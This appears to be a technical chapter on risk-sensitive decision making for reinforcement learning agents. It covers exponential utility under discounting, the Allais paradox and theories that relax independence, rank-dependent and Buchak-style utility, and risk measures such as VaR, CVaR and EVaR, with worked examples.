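Discounting makes an agent with exponential utility less sensitive to risk over time. If the return is $r + \gamma G'$, the agent faces $e^{k\gamma G'}$ after the first step, so its risk parameter is now $k\gamma$. After $t$ steps it is $k\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = -1$, the parameter is −0.12 after 20 steps, and the agent is close to risk-neutral. The best action in a state can therefore depend on the time, and *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* proves that over an infinite horizon the optimal policies need not be stationary, meaning the same at every step. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason such problems are hard to solve.

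Many algorithms avoid the difficulty by keeping $k$ fixed and applying the certainty equivalent again at every step:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{k}\log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{kV(s')} \right\}.$$

This nested version has a stationary optimal policy. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Expectation* that each pass of the recursion multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so repeated passes converge to a unique solution. They also show that, for a given policy, the gap between the nested value and the certainty equivalent of the whole return shrinks in proportion to $|k|$ as $k$ approaches 0.

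For larger $|k|$, the two can differ considerably, because the nested value depends on when uncertainty is resolved. Let $\gamma = 0.5$ and $k = -1$, and suppose a coin decides whether the agent receives 0 or 8 after two steps. The discounted return is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The nested value is 0.34 if the coin lands during the first step and 0.17 if it lands during the second. Exponential utility applied once to the return gives 0.57 in both cases. The nested agent therefore prefers the earlier coin flip even though both plans have the same distribution of returns, so no utility function of the return can represent its preferences.

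Risk aversion of this kind also slows learning. Fei and colleagues studied agents that learn over repeated episodes of fixed length, and measured their regret, the total shortfall in value compared with the best policy. They prove that any algorithm whose regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps must still have regret that grows exponentially with $|k|$ and the length of an episode. The certainty equivalent stays in the same range as the total reward, so the exponential growth is not due to the scale on which value is measured.

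The cause is rare bad outcomes. With $k = -1$, a return of 0 has about 22,000 times the weight of a return of 10. If a policy usually returns 10 but returns 0 once in 22,000 tries, its value is 9.3 instead of 10, and an agent that has tried it a thousand times will probably not have seen the 0. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) find that the number of samples needed for the nested version also grows at the same exponential rate, as $e^{|k|/(1-\gamma)}$, when the agent can query a simulator and each reward is at most 1. This matches the exponential factor in the known lower bound. For $k = -1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is about 22,000. The best earlier guarantee had its square, about 485 million.

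Algorithms that learn from single observed transitions face a further difficulty. With only one sampled next state, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the estimate is risk-neutral. Jonnalagadda and colleagues replace the term containing them with a bound based on relative entropy and a learned model of the transitions. The bound is exact only for the tilted transition probabilities that the opponent would choose, but the learned model approaches the true ones. They bound the resulting bias by an expression that is zero for deterministic transitions and grows as transitions become more random.

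### Turning a curved utility into a reward

Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out a Markov reward for the square root or logarithm of another reward's return. It also rules one out for exponential and quadratic utilities, apart from trivial cases. The theorem assumes a fixed discount of at least 0.5. Skalse and Abate do not know whether this assumption is necessary, but they point out that discounts in practice are usually at least 0.9.

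The restriction to a fixed discount matters for exponential utility. Let $G(h)$ be the undiscounted return of history $h$ and set $u(h) = 1 - e^{kG(h)}$ with $k$ negative. For a step $t$ with reward $r$,

$$u(t \cdot h) = (1 - e^{kr}) + e^{kr}\,u(h).$$

This has the form of Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem, with $1 - e^{kr}$ as the new reward and $e^{kr}$ as the discount. With $k = -1$, each can earns 0.63 and multiplies everything later by 0.37. Exponential utility therefore satisfies all five of their axioms if no reward is negative. A dead battery, with reward −3, would need a multiplier of about 20, which memorylessness allows but their main theorem does not.

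For other utilities, the designer can add the running total to the state and pay the agent the change in utility at each step, as with the square-root owner. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extend this to discounted returns. They call the running total stock and update it by

$$C' = \frac{C + r}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones, which the agent discounts from the present step. Their construction requires the utility $f$ to satisfy, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and every total $c$,

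$$f(\gamma c) = \alpha f(c) + (1-\alpha) f(0).$$

The agent then maximises the expected sum of the rewards

$$\tilde r = \alpha f(C') - f(C) + (1-\alpha) f(0),$$

with $\alpha$ as the discount. The intermediate terms cancel, and what remains is the utility of the whole discounted return, up to a constant.

For the square root, $\alpha = \sqrt{\gamma}$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.81$, so $\alpha = 0.9$. If the agent starts with a stock of zero and earns 1 twice, the new rewards are 1 and 0.384. Their discounted sum is $1 + 0.9 \times 0.384 = 1.345$, which equals $\sqrt{1 + 0.81}$. For discounted problems that never end, Ávila Pires and colleagues also limit how steep $f$ can be, and the square root exceeds that limit near zero. A utility that penalises only the shortfall below a target meets both conditions if the agent starts with a stock equal to minus the target.

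Exponential utility fails the condition whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, since no single $\alpha$ works for every total. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, no reward based on the state and this form of stock gives an objective equivalent to the original. The designer can still use the difference in utility as the reward if the state also records how much discounting has occurred. More generally, Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, show that one can optimise the certainty equivalent of a total or discounted cost by solving an ordinary decision process with an extended state.

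Tracking the running total makes the state larger, often by adding a continuous variable. Zhang and colleagues note that existing methods for discounted problems then have to divide this variable into a grid or approximate the value function. Neural networks can take the running total as one more input. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained such an agent on the video game Pong and set the desired score through the initial stock. The same trained agent could reach various scores within a range.

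They argue that choosing a utility and deriving the reward from it can be easier than writing the reward directly. To show how badly direct design can go, they cite Knox and colleagues' review of published reward functions for autonomous driving. Even under the most risk-averse of these functions, a policy would count as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers do.

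### Rabin's calibration argument

A curved utility has little effect on small gambles, because the risk premium is roughly proportional to the variance, so halving the stakes cuts the premium to about a quarter. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Rabin, 2000) proves that if a concave utility of wealth makes someone even slightly cautious about modest stakes, it makes them absurdly cautious about large ones.

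Suppose that someone, whatever their wealth, turns down a coin flip between losing \$100 and winning \$110. Losing \$100 must then lower their utility at least as much as winning \$110 would raise it. Since their utility function is concave, a dollar at the bottom of the \$210 range between these outcomes must be worth at least 1.1 times as much to them as a dollar at the top. The same holds for each successive \$210 range of wealth.

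Count a dollar at the person's current wealth as 1 unit of utility. Unlimited winnings then add at most

$$210 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{1.1} + \frac{1}{1.1^2} + \cdots\right) = 2310$$

units. In the other direction, each dollar is worth at least 10 per cent more for every \$210 lost, so losing \$1,680 costs at least 2,401 units. The person must therefore refuse a coin flip between losing \$1,680 and winning any amount, even a billion dollars. Someone with an exponential utility who only just turns down the first bet has $k$ of about −0.0009 per dollar, and refuses every prize once the possible loss reaches about \$763.

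One reply is that the person may not turn down the small bet at every level of wealth. The argument depends on refusals over a wide range of wealth, since each step uses a refusal at a different level. An agent with square-root utility, for example, turns down the bet only when its wealth is below about \$550.

Another reply, from Cox and Sadiraj, is that Rabin's problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income, as *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) reports. If the utility applies to the gain or loss from each bet, refusing the same bet at many levels of wealth reveals only one fact about the utility function, and the chain of \$210 steps does not follow. The independence axiom does not determine which description of the outcomes is right. Critics respond that evaluating changes instead of final wealth already abandons much of the traditional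 theory. Rabin suspected that the main cause of small-stakes caution is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

A designer who wants an agent to give up noticeable reward to avoid small gambles faces the same problem. A utility function curved enough to produce this behaviour over a wide range of totals will also make the agent refuse very favourable large gambles. Restarting the running total at zero in each episode reduces the problem, much as defining utility over income does, because the function then applies only to the returns possible in one episode.

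Giving up independence does not automatically solve the problem. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general theories of choice that do not use expected utility.

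## Theories of choice that relax independence

Economists had reason to doubt independence long before Rabin's argument about small bets. Many people violate the axiom in the pair of choices that Allais published in 1953 and, on reflection, see nothing wrong with doing so. Most theories that replace independence with a weaker condition were designed to accommodate these choices.

### The two Allais choices

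Allais stated the prizes in French francs, but later versions use dollars. Suppose someone draws one ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls, and the options pay as follows.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| B | \$5 million | nothing | \$1 million |
| C | \$1 million | \$1 million | nothing |
| D | \$5 million | nothing | nothing |

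The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D. The common pattern is to take the certain million in the first choice and the 10 per cent chance of \$5 million in the second. No utility function fits both. Writing $u(1)$ for the utility of \$1 million and so on, preferring A to B means

$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(1)$ from both sides leaves $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$. Preferring D to C means

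$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ leaves $0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1)$, which is the opposite inequality.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, trace the conflict to independence. Let $L$ be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of \$5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. If one of the first eleven balls is drawn, A and C give \$1 million, while B and D give $L$. For the other 89 balls, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so independence requires the agent to make both choices by comparing \$1 million with $L$.

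Allais thought the common pattern reasonable. His more interesting argument is that the 1 per cent chance of nothing on ball 11 matters more in B than in D. It makes B, an otherwise safe option, risky, but makes little difference in D, where the agent already faces an 89 per cent chance of nothing. In Machina's triangle, someone who reasons like this has steep indifference curves near the corner for a certain million and flatter ones near the corner for nothing, so the curves fan out.

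### How often people choose this way

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. In John Conlisk's 1989 experiment, which used large imaginary prizes, 44 per cent of 236 people chose A and D, 7 per cent chose B and C, and the rest chose consistently with expected utility. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller found the A-and-D pattern in 34 per cent of a sample of the Dutch public when the prizes were imaginary millions, but in only 19 per cent when the top prize was real and worth about \$28. Among students playing for small prizes in a laboratory, the rate was 5 to 7 per cent.

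Blavatskyy and colleagues also find the pattern more often when experimenters list each option's final probabilities than when they present the option in stages, perhaps because stages make the shared part of the two options easier to see. The opposite pattern is often more common when the riskier option moves about as much probability to the worst prize as to the best. In one such experiment, 56 per cent chose B and C and 3 per cent chose A and D.

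Allais devised a second test, the common ratio effect. People choose between a sure payment and a chance $p$ of a larger one, and then between the same two prizes with both probabilities multiplied by a fraction $r$. Independence again requires people to choose the same prize both times. In a 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80 per cent chose the sure payment, but 65 per cent chose the chance of the larger prize when both probabilities were reduced.

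Random error can produce a milder version of this shift even if everyone maximises expected utility. Multiplying the probabilities by 1/4 cuts the difference in expected utility between the options to a quarter. If people's errors stay the same size, their choices move towards 50-50, and fewer of them pick the safer option. McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) made this criticism and asked people for valuations instead of choices, which showed no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations are biased under the same assumptions about error, and count an effect only when the majority switches sides, which errors of this kind cannot cause. By that standard, 41 per cent of 143 earlier experiments show the common ratio effect and 7 per cent show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues'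 own experiments, the figures are 10 per cent each.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of prizes. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated an agent that violates independence by design and gave it 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The agent showed the common ratio effect in only 383 of them, all with options of similar average value. The violations are real, then, but experimenters have mostly tested prizes for which they expected to find them.

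### Local utilities and betweenness

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, asked how much of the standard theory survives if independence goes and nothing specific takes its place. He kept complete, transitive and continuous preferences and added only that they are smooth. Let $V(P)$ be the value of a lottery $P$. For any lottery $P'$ close to it, smoothness means that

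$$V(P') - V(P) \approx \sum_i (p'_i - p_i)\, U(x_i; P).$$

This is how an expected-utility maximiser would value the change, except that the utility function $U(\cdot\,; P)$ depends on the starting lottery $P$. Machina called $U(\cdot\,; P)$ the local utility function. For example, an agent that ranks lotteries by their mean minus half their variance has the local utility $x - \tfrac{1}{2}(x - \mu)^2$ at any lottery with mean $\mu$, so its local utility function changes whenever the mean does.

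Many familiar results still hold. If every local utility function is concave, the agent dislikes any increase in spread that leaves the mean unchanged. The Allais pattern appears if local utilities become more risk-averse as lotteries improve, so that the agent avoids risking a nearly certain million but gambles when it will probably get nothing. Because the theory is so general, we can infer little about an agent's choices in one region from its choices in another. Honda and Sun (2024) also let the utility function vary between lotteries, and their model ranges from very flexible to a single utility function for all lotteries.

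Soo Hong Chew and Eddie Dekel studied a more specific replacement for independence, called betweenness. It requires that if $A$ is better than $B$, any mixture of the two is worse than $A$ and better than $B$. Indifference curves in the triangle are still straight, as under independence, but they need not be parallel, because betweenness does not concern mixtures with a third lottery.

The best-known example is weighted utility, which HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility* credits to Chew and Kenneth MacCrimmon. It divides one expectation by another:

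$$V(P) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, g(x_i)\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i p_i\, g(x_i)}.$$

Here $v$ is the value of an outcome and $g$ is a positive weight that makes some outcomes count for more than their probability alone would imply. Chew and Epstein (1989) note that the formula's indifference curves are straight. Let $v$ be 0 for nothing and 1 for \$5 million, and suppose that getting nothing has three times the weight of either prize. Both Allais choices then follow if \$1 million is valued between about 0.77 and 0.90. With equal weights, the formula reduces to expected utility and both limits equal 10/11.

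Betweenness does not describe people's choices well either. In *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability*, Camerer and Ho report that violations are widespread in experiments, though less systematic when the experimenter presents a mixture in stages.

### Rank-dependent utility

Another approach keeps one utility function and changes how probabilities enter the calculation. Simply replacing each $p_i$ with a transformed probability $w(p_i)$ can make an agent refuse a gamble that cannot leave it worse off. With $w(p) = p^2$ and utility equal to money, a certain \$1 scores 1, while a coin flip between \$1 and \$1.01 scores $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1.01 = 0.50$, so the agent would choose the certain \$1.

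In 1982 John Quiggin avoided this by transforming the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Order the outcomes from worst to best, $x_1 \le \dots \le x_n$, and let $q_i = p_i + \dots + p_n$ be the probability of getting $x_i$ or better, with $q_{n+1} = 0$. Then

$$V(P) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[w(q_i) - w(q_{i+1})\bigr]\, u(x_i),$$

where $w$ rises from $w(0) = 0$ to $w(1) = 1$. The weights always add up to 1, and $w(p) = p$ gives expected utility. A convex function such as $p^2$ moves weight from the best outcomes to the worst.

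That function is enough to fit the Allais choices. Let $u$ be the square root of the prize in millions. The certain million scores 1, and B scores

$$(0.99^2 - 0.10^2) \times 1 + 0.10^2 \times \sqrt{5} = 0.992.$$

In the second choice, C scores $0.11^2 = 0.012$ and D scores $0.10^2 \times \sqrt{5} = 0.022$, so the agent picks A and D. If the agent keeps the square root but leaves the probabilities untransformed, B scores 1.11, and the agent picks B and D.

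The formula also captures Allais's point about ball 11. In B, the 1 per cent chance of nothing has a weight of $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$, twice its probability. In the second choice, cutting the chance of a prize from 11 to 10 per cent removes a weight of only $0.11^2 - 0.10^2 = 0.0021$, so the same ball matters nearly ten times as much in the first choice as in the second. With $w(p) = p^2$ and nothing at utility 0, the formula fits both choices whenever \$5 million has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of \$1 million, so utility does not have to be a square root.

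Rank-dependent utility usually violates betweenness as well as independence. With $w(p) = p^2$, a coin flip between utilities 0 and 1 is worth 0.25, the same as a certain utility of 0.25. An even mixture of the two is worth only $0.75^2 \times 0.25 + 0.25^2 \times 0.75 \approx 0.19$. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two options but prefers either one to an even mixture of them.

### Yaari's dual theory

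Menahem Yaari's dual theory (1987) is the special case in which $u$ is linear, as *Dual Betweenness* (Safra and Segal, 1998) describes it. The theory is linear in money and can curve in probability, the reverse of expected utility, so all of its risk aversion comes from $w$. Yaari replaced independence with an axiom about mixing payoffs. If $A$ is better than $B$, then half of $A$'s payoff plus half of $C$'s must be better than half of $B$'s plus half of $C$'s, provided that all three lotteries pay well and badly in the same circumstances.

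With $w(p) = p^2$, Yaari's agent values a coin flip that pays 0 or 2 at 0.5, however much it already has, and one that pays 0 or 20 at 5. Valuations under exponential utility don't depend on the running total either, but with $k = -1$ the second flip is worth only 0.69. For Yaari's agent, the value of a gamble is proportional to its stakes, which helps with Rabin's problem. With $w(1/2) = 0.47$, the agent turns down a coin flip between losing \$100 and winning \$110 but accepts one between losing \$1,680 and winning \$1,900.

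Yaari's theory, under which \$5 million is worth five times as much as \$1 million, can produce the Allais pattern, but it needs a more cautious $w$ than $p^2$, which makes B better than A. With $p^3$, B scores 0.974 against A's 1, and D still beats C. Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction of cases, is also a case of Yaari's theory.

### Buchak's case for caring about spread

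Quiggin's formula can describe people who misjudge probabilities. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that someone who judges them perfectly can still rationally follow such a rule. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, writes it as a sum of improvements:

$$\mathrm{REU}(P) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(q_i)\,\bigl[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\bigr], \qquad u(x_0) = 0.$$

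This is Quiggin's formula rearranged, with a risk function $r$ in place of $w$. In her example, a start-up has a 20 per cent chance of leading to an outcome with utility 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. A dull, stable job has utility 4 for certain. The start-up guarantees utility 1, adds 3 with probability 0.8, another 2 with probability 0.3 and a final 1 with probability 0.01. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than the job. With $r(p) = p^2$, its value is

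$$1 + 0.64 \times 3 + 0.09 \times 2 + 0.0001 \times 1 = 3.10,$$

and the cautious person takes the job.

Buchak argues that utilities measure how much a person wants each outcome and probabilities measure how likely it is, but neither determines how far a gain in the luckier cases makes up for a loss in the unluckier ones. Expected utility theory requires everyone to weigh these gains and losses in proportion to their probability, and Buchak sees no reason why people with different attitudes should have to do so. Someone who makes the Allais choices can consistently explain that they chose A over B because its minimum is far higher, and went for the larger prize between C and D because their minimums are the same. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, cites a 1968 study by MacCrimmon in which about 40 per cent of people made the Allais choices but 80 per cent judged this kind of reasoning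 the more logical. The latter figure fell to 50 per cent in a second version of the experiment. These answers show that people find the reasoning attractive, but not that it is sound. Buchak also disputes the charge that the agents she describes expose themselves to a sure loss.

Thoma and Weisberg raise a practical difficulty for Buchak's theory. Money is a means to other things, so \$1 million is itself a gamble over how life will go. An expected-utility maximiser can replace that gamble with a single number, as the traveller did with Bangkok. Buchak's agent cannot, because the contribution of a gamble depends on the larger gamble that contains it. Thoma and Weisberg replaced the three prizes with bell curves centred on utilities 0, 1 and 2. When the curves had a spread of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form $p^x$ produced the Allais pattern. Buchak answers that lopsided curves are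 more realistic, since a million mostly protects against the worst outcomes, and that they restore the pattern over a wider range. She adds that people in thought experiments take the prizes at face value. Even so, her rule gives reliable advice only to someone who describes outcomes in terms of what they ultimately care about.

In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) extends the risk function to allow infinite weights, so an agent can give absolute priority to the worst outcome, the best outcome, or both.

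### Putting risk into the outcomes

*Risk and Rationality* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) lists two alternatives to rejecting expected utility: calling the Allais choices irrational, or describing the options differently. On the second alternative, drawing ball 11 after choosing B is worse than drawing it after choosing D, because the agent gave up a certain million. If the first outcome is described as "nothing, with regret" and the second as "nothing", they can have different utilities, and the choices no longer contradict expected utility.

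With square-root utility and plain "nothing" at 0, preferring A to B requires "nothing, with regret" to have a utility below −11.4, on a scale where \$1 million is worth 1. This is a substantial claim about the person, and other choices could refute it. But a defender of independence may pick a new figure for each choice. If outcomes can differ merely because they follow from different options, no two options share an outcome. Any ranking then fits expected utility, because one can give each option a number that reflects its rank and assign that number to all its outcomes. Independence no longer rules out any pattern of choice, since there are no shared outcomes to compare.

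Philosophers have therefore tried to limit redescription. John Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier objects that a reason someone could have had may not be the reason they acted on. Baccelli and Mongin add that it is hard to find out whether people divide outcomes as the theorist does.

*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, gives a stricter version. He assigns utility to pairs of an outcome and an act, and requires the utility of each pair to equal the outcome's ordinary utility multiplied by its decision weight and divided by its probability. The expected value of these utilities equals Buchak's value. In the Allais fit above, \$5 million won through B has a utility of 0.22, compared with 2.24 for a guaranteed \$5 million. One risk function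 fixes all the adjustments, so the defender can no longer choose them freely.

Buchak objects that utilities should attach to ends, and that a pair of this kind mixes the end with the means. Pettigrew replies that people often care how an outcome came about. For example, a death one causes is worse than the same death caused by someone else. But the adjustments mark down different outcomes depending on where the original utility scale has its zero, even though moving the zero changes no preference. If getting nothing has utility 0, they lower the utility of the \$5 million and leave that of getting nothing unchanged. If the \$5 million has utility 0, they leave its utility unchanged and lower the utilities of the other two outcomes. The new utilities thus reproduce the choices without identifying what the agent minds about B. They also permit exactly the choices that Buchak's theory permits,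 so calling the result expected utility does not settle the dispute over those choices.

Baccelli and Mongin test the reply using existing theories of regret and disappointment. Regret comes from comparing what each option would have paid on the same ball. On balls 1 to 11, A compares with B exactly as C compares with D, and the other balls cause no regret, so standard regret theories cannot produce the Allais pattern. Disappointment comes from comparing a result with what the same option might have paid on other balls. In Allais's francs, B averages 139 million and D averages 50 million, so getting nothing is more disappointing after B. This does produce the pattern, but only by making the value of the result on ball 11 depend on the other balls, which the axiom forbids for the original outcomes.

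Redescribing outcomes leaves the independence axiom with some content when the added feature is something that happens. If a user becomes upset after a loss, for example, that event can be part of an agent's history, and a utility function can penalise it. But the axiom becomes empty when the added feature is only the probability of something that did not happen. Two identical histories would then need different utilities because different policies produced them, but any reward computed from the history would be the same for both.

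### Geometric rationality

The researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects independence for the sake of fairness between several sets of preferences. An agent that is geometrically rational, in his sense, has several utility functions $u_k$ with weights $\lambda_k$ that sum to 1. It takes the expectation of each and then combines them in a geometric average:

$$V(P) = \prod_k \bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[u_k]\bigr)^{\lambda_k}.$$

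*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a restatement from December 2025, builds such an agent up from simpler parts.

Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob may get a job in California, which he would like best. Suppose Alice gives Atlanta a utility of 1 and the other two places 0.5, while Bob gives California 1, Boston 0.5 and Atlanta 0.2. With equal weights, the couple can compare the products of their utilities. Boston scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and Atlanta scores $1 \times 0.2 = 0.20$, so they would choose Boston.

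Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of the job, and they must choose a city in case it falls through. Atlanta as the fallback gives Alice an expected utility of 0.6 and Bob 0.84, for a product of 0.504. Boston gives them 0.5 and 0.9, for a product of 0.45. They choose Atlanta, because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants. Mixing both cities with the same chance of California has reversed the couple's preference, which violates independence. Such an agent may also prefer a coin flip to either of its results. If each person values only their own favourite city, either city for certain scores 0, but a coin flip between them scores above 0 because it gives both people a positive expected utility.

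Some critics deny that a couple has preferences in the sense the axioms require, and regard the geometric average as a rule for bargaining. Others suggest a contract under which, if the job falls through, the couple moves to Boston and Bob more than compensates Alice. Garrabrant's example assumes that no such compensation is practical. It also requires the couple to move to Atlanta after the job falls through, although they would have chosen Boston if California had never been a possibility.

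## Risk measures that break independence

A risk measure is a rule that assigns one number to a whole distribution of returns. The can-collecting robot's second owner uses such a measure, looking only at the average of the worst tenth of cases. Several risk measures come from finance, where banks and their regulators want a single figure for how much a portfolio could lose. The measures in this section are static, meaning the agent applies them once, to its total return.

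### The main measures

Let $X$ be the return, with larger values better. The robot again has a low battery and two steps left. Recharging gives a guaranteed return of 1. Searching twice returns 2 with probability 0.81 and −2 otherwise, for an average of 1.24. Every measure below assigns a guaranteed return of 1 the value 1, so the robot searches only if searching scores higher than 1.

The simplest measure subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

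$$\mathbb{E}[X] - c\,\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

Searching has a variance of 2.46, so the robot recharges if $c$ is above about 0.1.

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, define it at level $\alpha$ as

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup\{z : P(X < z) \le \alpha\},$$

the highest target that the agent misses with probability at most $\alpha$. At the 10 per cent level, searching is worth −2. At the 25 per cent level it is worth 2, and it would still be worth 2 if a dead battery cost a thousand times as much.

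Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks beyond the threshold and averages everything in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_X(t)\,dt,$$

where $q_X(t)$ is the $t$-quantile of the return. Finance texts also call it expected shortfall. For the worst half of cases, the dead battery takes up 0.19 of the 0.5 and success takes up the other 0.31. Searching is therefore worth $(0.19 \times (-2) + 0.31 \times 2)/0.5 = 0.48$, and the robot recharges. It does so at every level below 0.76.

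Entropic value at risk (EVaR) starts from the exponential certainty equivalent $V_k$ and chooses the most favourable risk parameter, minus a charge that is larger for parameters near zero:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{\beta > 0}\left\{ V_{-\beta}(X) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha} \right\}.$$

EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it values searching at −0.93.

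A distorted mean gives each quantile its own weight:

$$\int_0^1 g'(t)\,q_X(t)\,dt,$$

where $g$ rises from 0 to 1. The ordinary mean has $g(t) = t$. Marthe and colleagues obtain CVaR from $g(t) = \min(t/\alpha, 1)$, which gives quantiles in the worst fraction a weight of $1/\alpha$ and the rest no weight. One can also put all the weight on the best cases. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest this for problems such as searching for new algorithms, where one exceptional result is very valuable and a designer can throw the poor ones away.

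### What coherence requires

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. Finance texts usually state these properties for losses or required capital. For a measure $V$ of returns, the properties are as follows.

Monotonicity requires $V(X) \ge V(Y)$ whenever $X$ pays at least as much as $Y$ in every scenario. Translation invariance requires $V(X + m) = V(X) + m$, so adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises the value by that amount. Howard and Matheson called this the delta property. Positive homogeneity requires $V(\lambda X) = \lambda V(X)$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$, so doubling every payoff doubles the value. Superadditivity requires $V(X + Y) \ge V(X) + V(Y)$, so two positions held together are worth at least the sum of their separate values.

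VaR fails the last of these. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4 per cent chance of losing 1. At the 5 per cent level, each loan has a VaR of 0. The chance that at least one loses money is 7.84 per cent, so the pair has a VaR of −1. A bank that follows VaR may therefore prefer one large loan to two smaller ones. CVaR values each loan at −0.8 and the pair at −1.03, which is better than the sum of the separate values, −1.6. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) describes CVaR as the least demanding measure that is always at least as strict as VaR, depends only on the distribution and does not penalise diversification.

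Mean minus variance fails three of the four properties. Variance grows with the square of the stakes, so the measure is not homogeneous, and it is not superadditive for positions that rise and fall together. The failure of monotonicity is more serious, because the agent can turn down a gamble that can never leave it worse off. With $c = 2$, a certain 0 scores 0, while an even chance of 0 or 2 has mean 1 and variance 1 and scores −1.

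| Measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Homogeneous | Superadditive | Satisfies independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential certainty equivalent | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mean minus variance | no | yes | no | no | no |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| EVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The mean is the only measure that can have every property in the table. Only linear and exponential utilities have the delta property, a result that Föllmer and Weber trace to Bruno de Finetti in 1931, and exponential utility is not homogeneous. A designer who wants both coherence and expected utility can therefore use only the mean.

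One could give up homogeneity instead. Föllmer and Weber find it questionable because it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable at any size. They concentrate on convexity, a weaker requirement that splitting money evenly between two positions be worth at least the average of their values. The exponential certainty equivalent satisfies convexity.

Under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure is the lowest average return over some fixed set of probability models. For CVaR, the set contains every model in which no outcome is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as in the original. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance of a dead battery can rise from 0.19 to 0.38, and the average return is then $0.62 \times 2 - 0.38 \times 2 = 0.48$, as before. For EVaR, the set contains every model whose relative entropy from the original is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$, and the chance of a dead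 battery can reach 0.73 at the same $\alpha$. EVaR's set contains every model in CVaR's, so EVaR is never higher than CVaR.

### CVaR as a case of Yaari's theory

CVaR is Yaari's theory with the following transformation of $q$, the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome:

$$w(q) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{1-q}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

This function is zero until $q$ exceeds $1-\alpha$, so the best outcomes get no weight, and then it rises linearly to 1. For the robot's search with $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance of a return of 2 is 0.81 and $w(0.81) = 0.62$. The value is again $0.38 \times (-2) + 0.62 \times 2 = 0.48$. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also links distorted means to Yaari's axiom about mixing payoffs.

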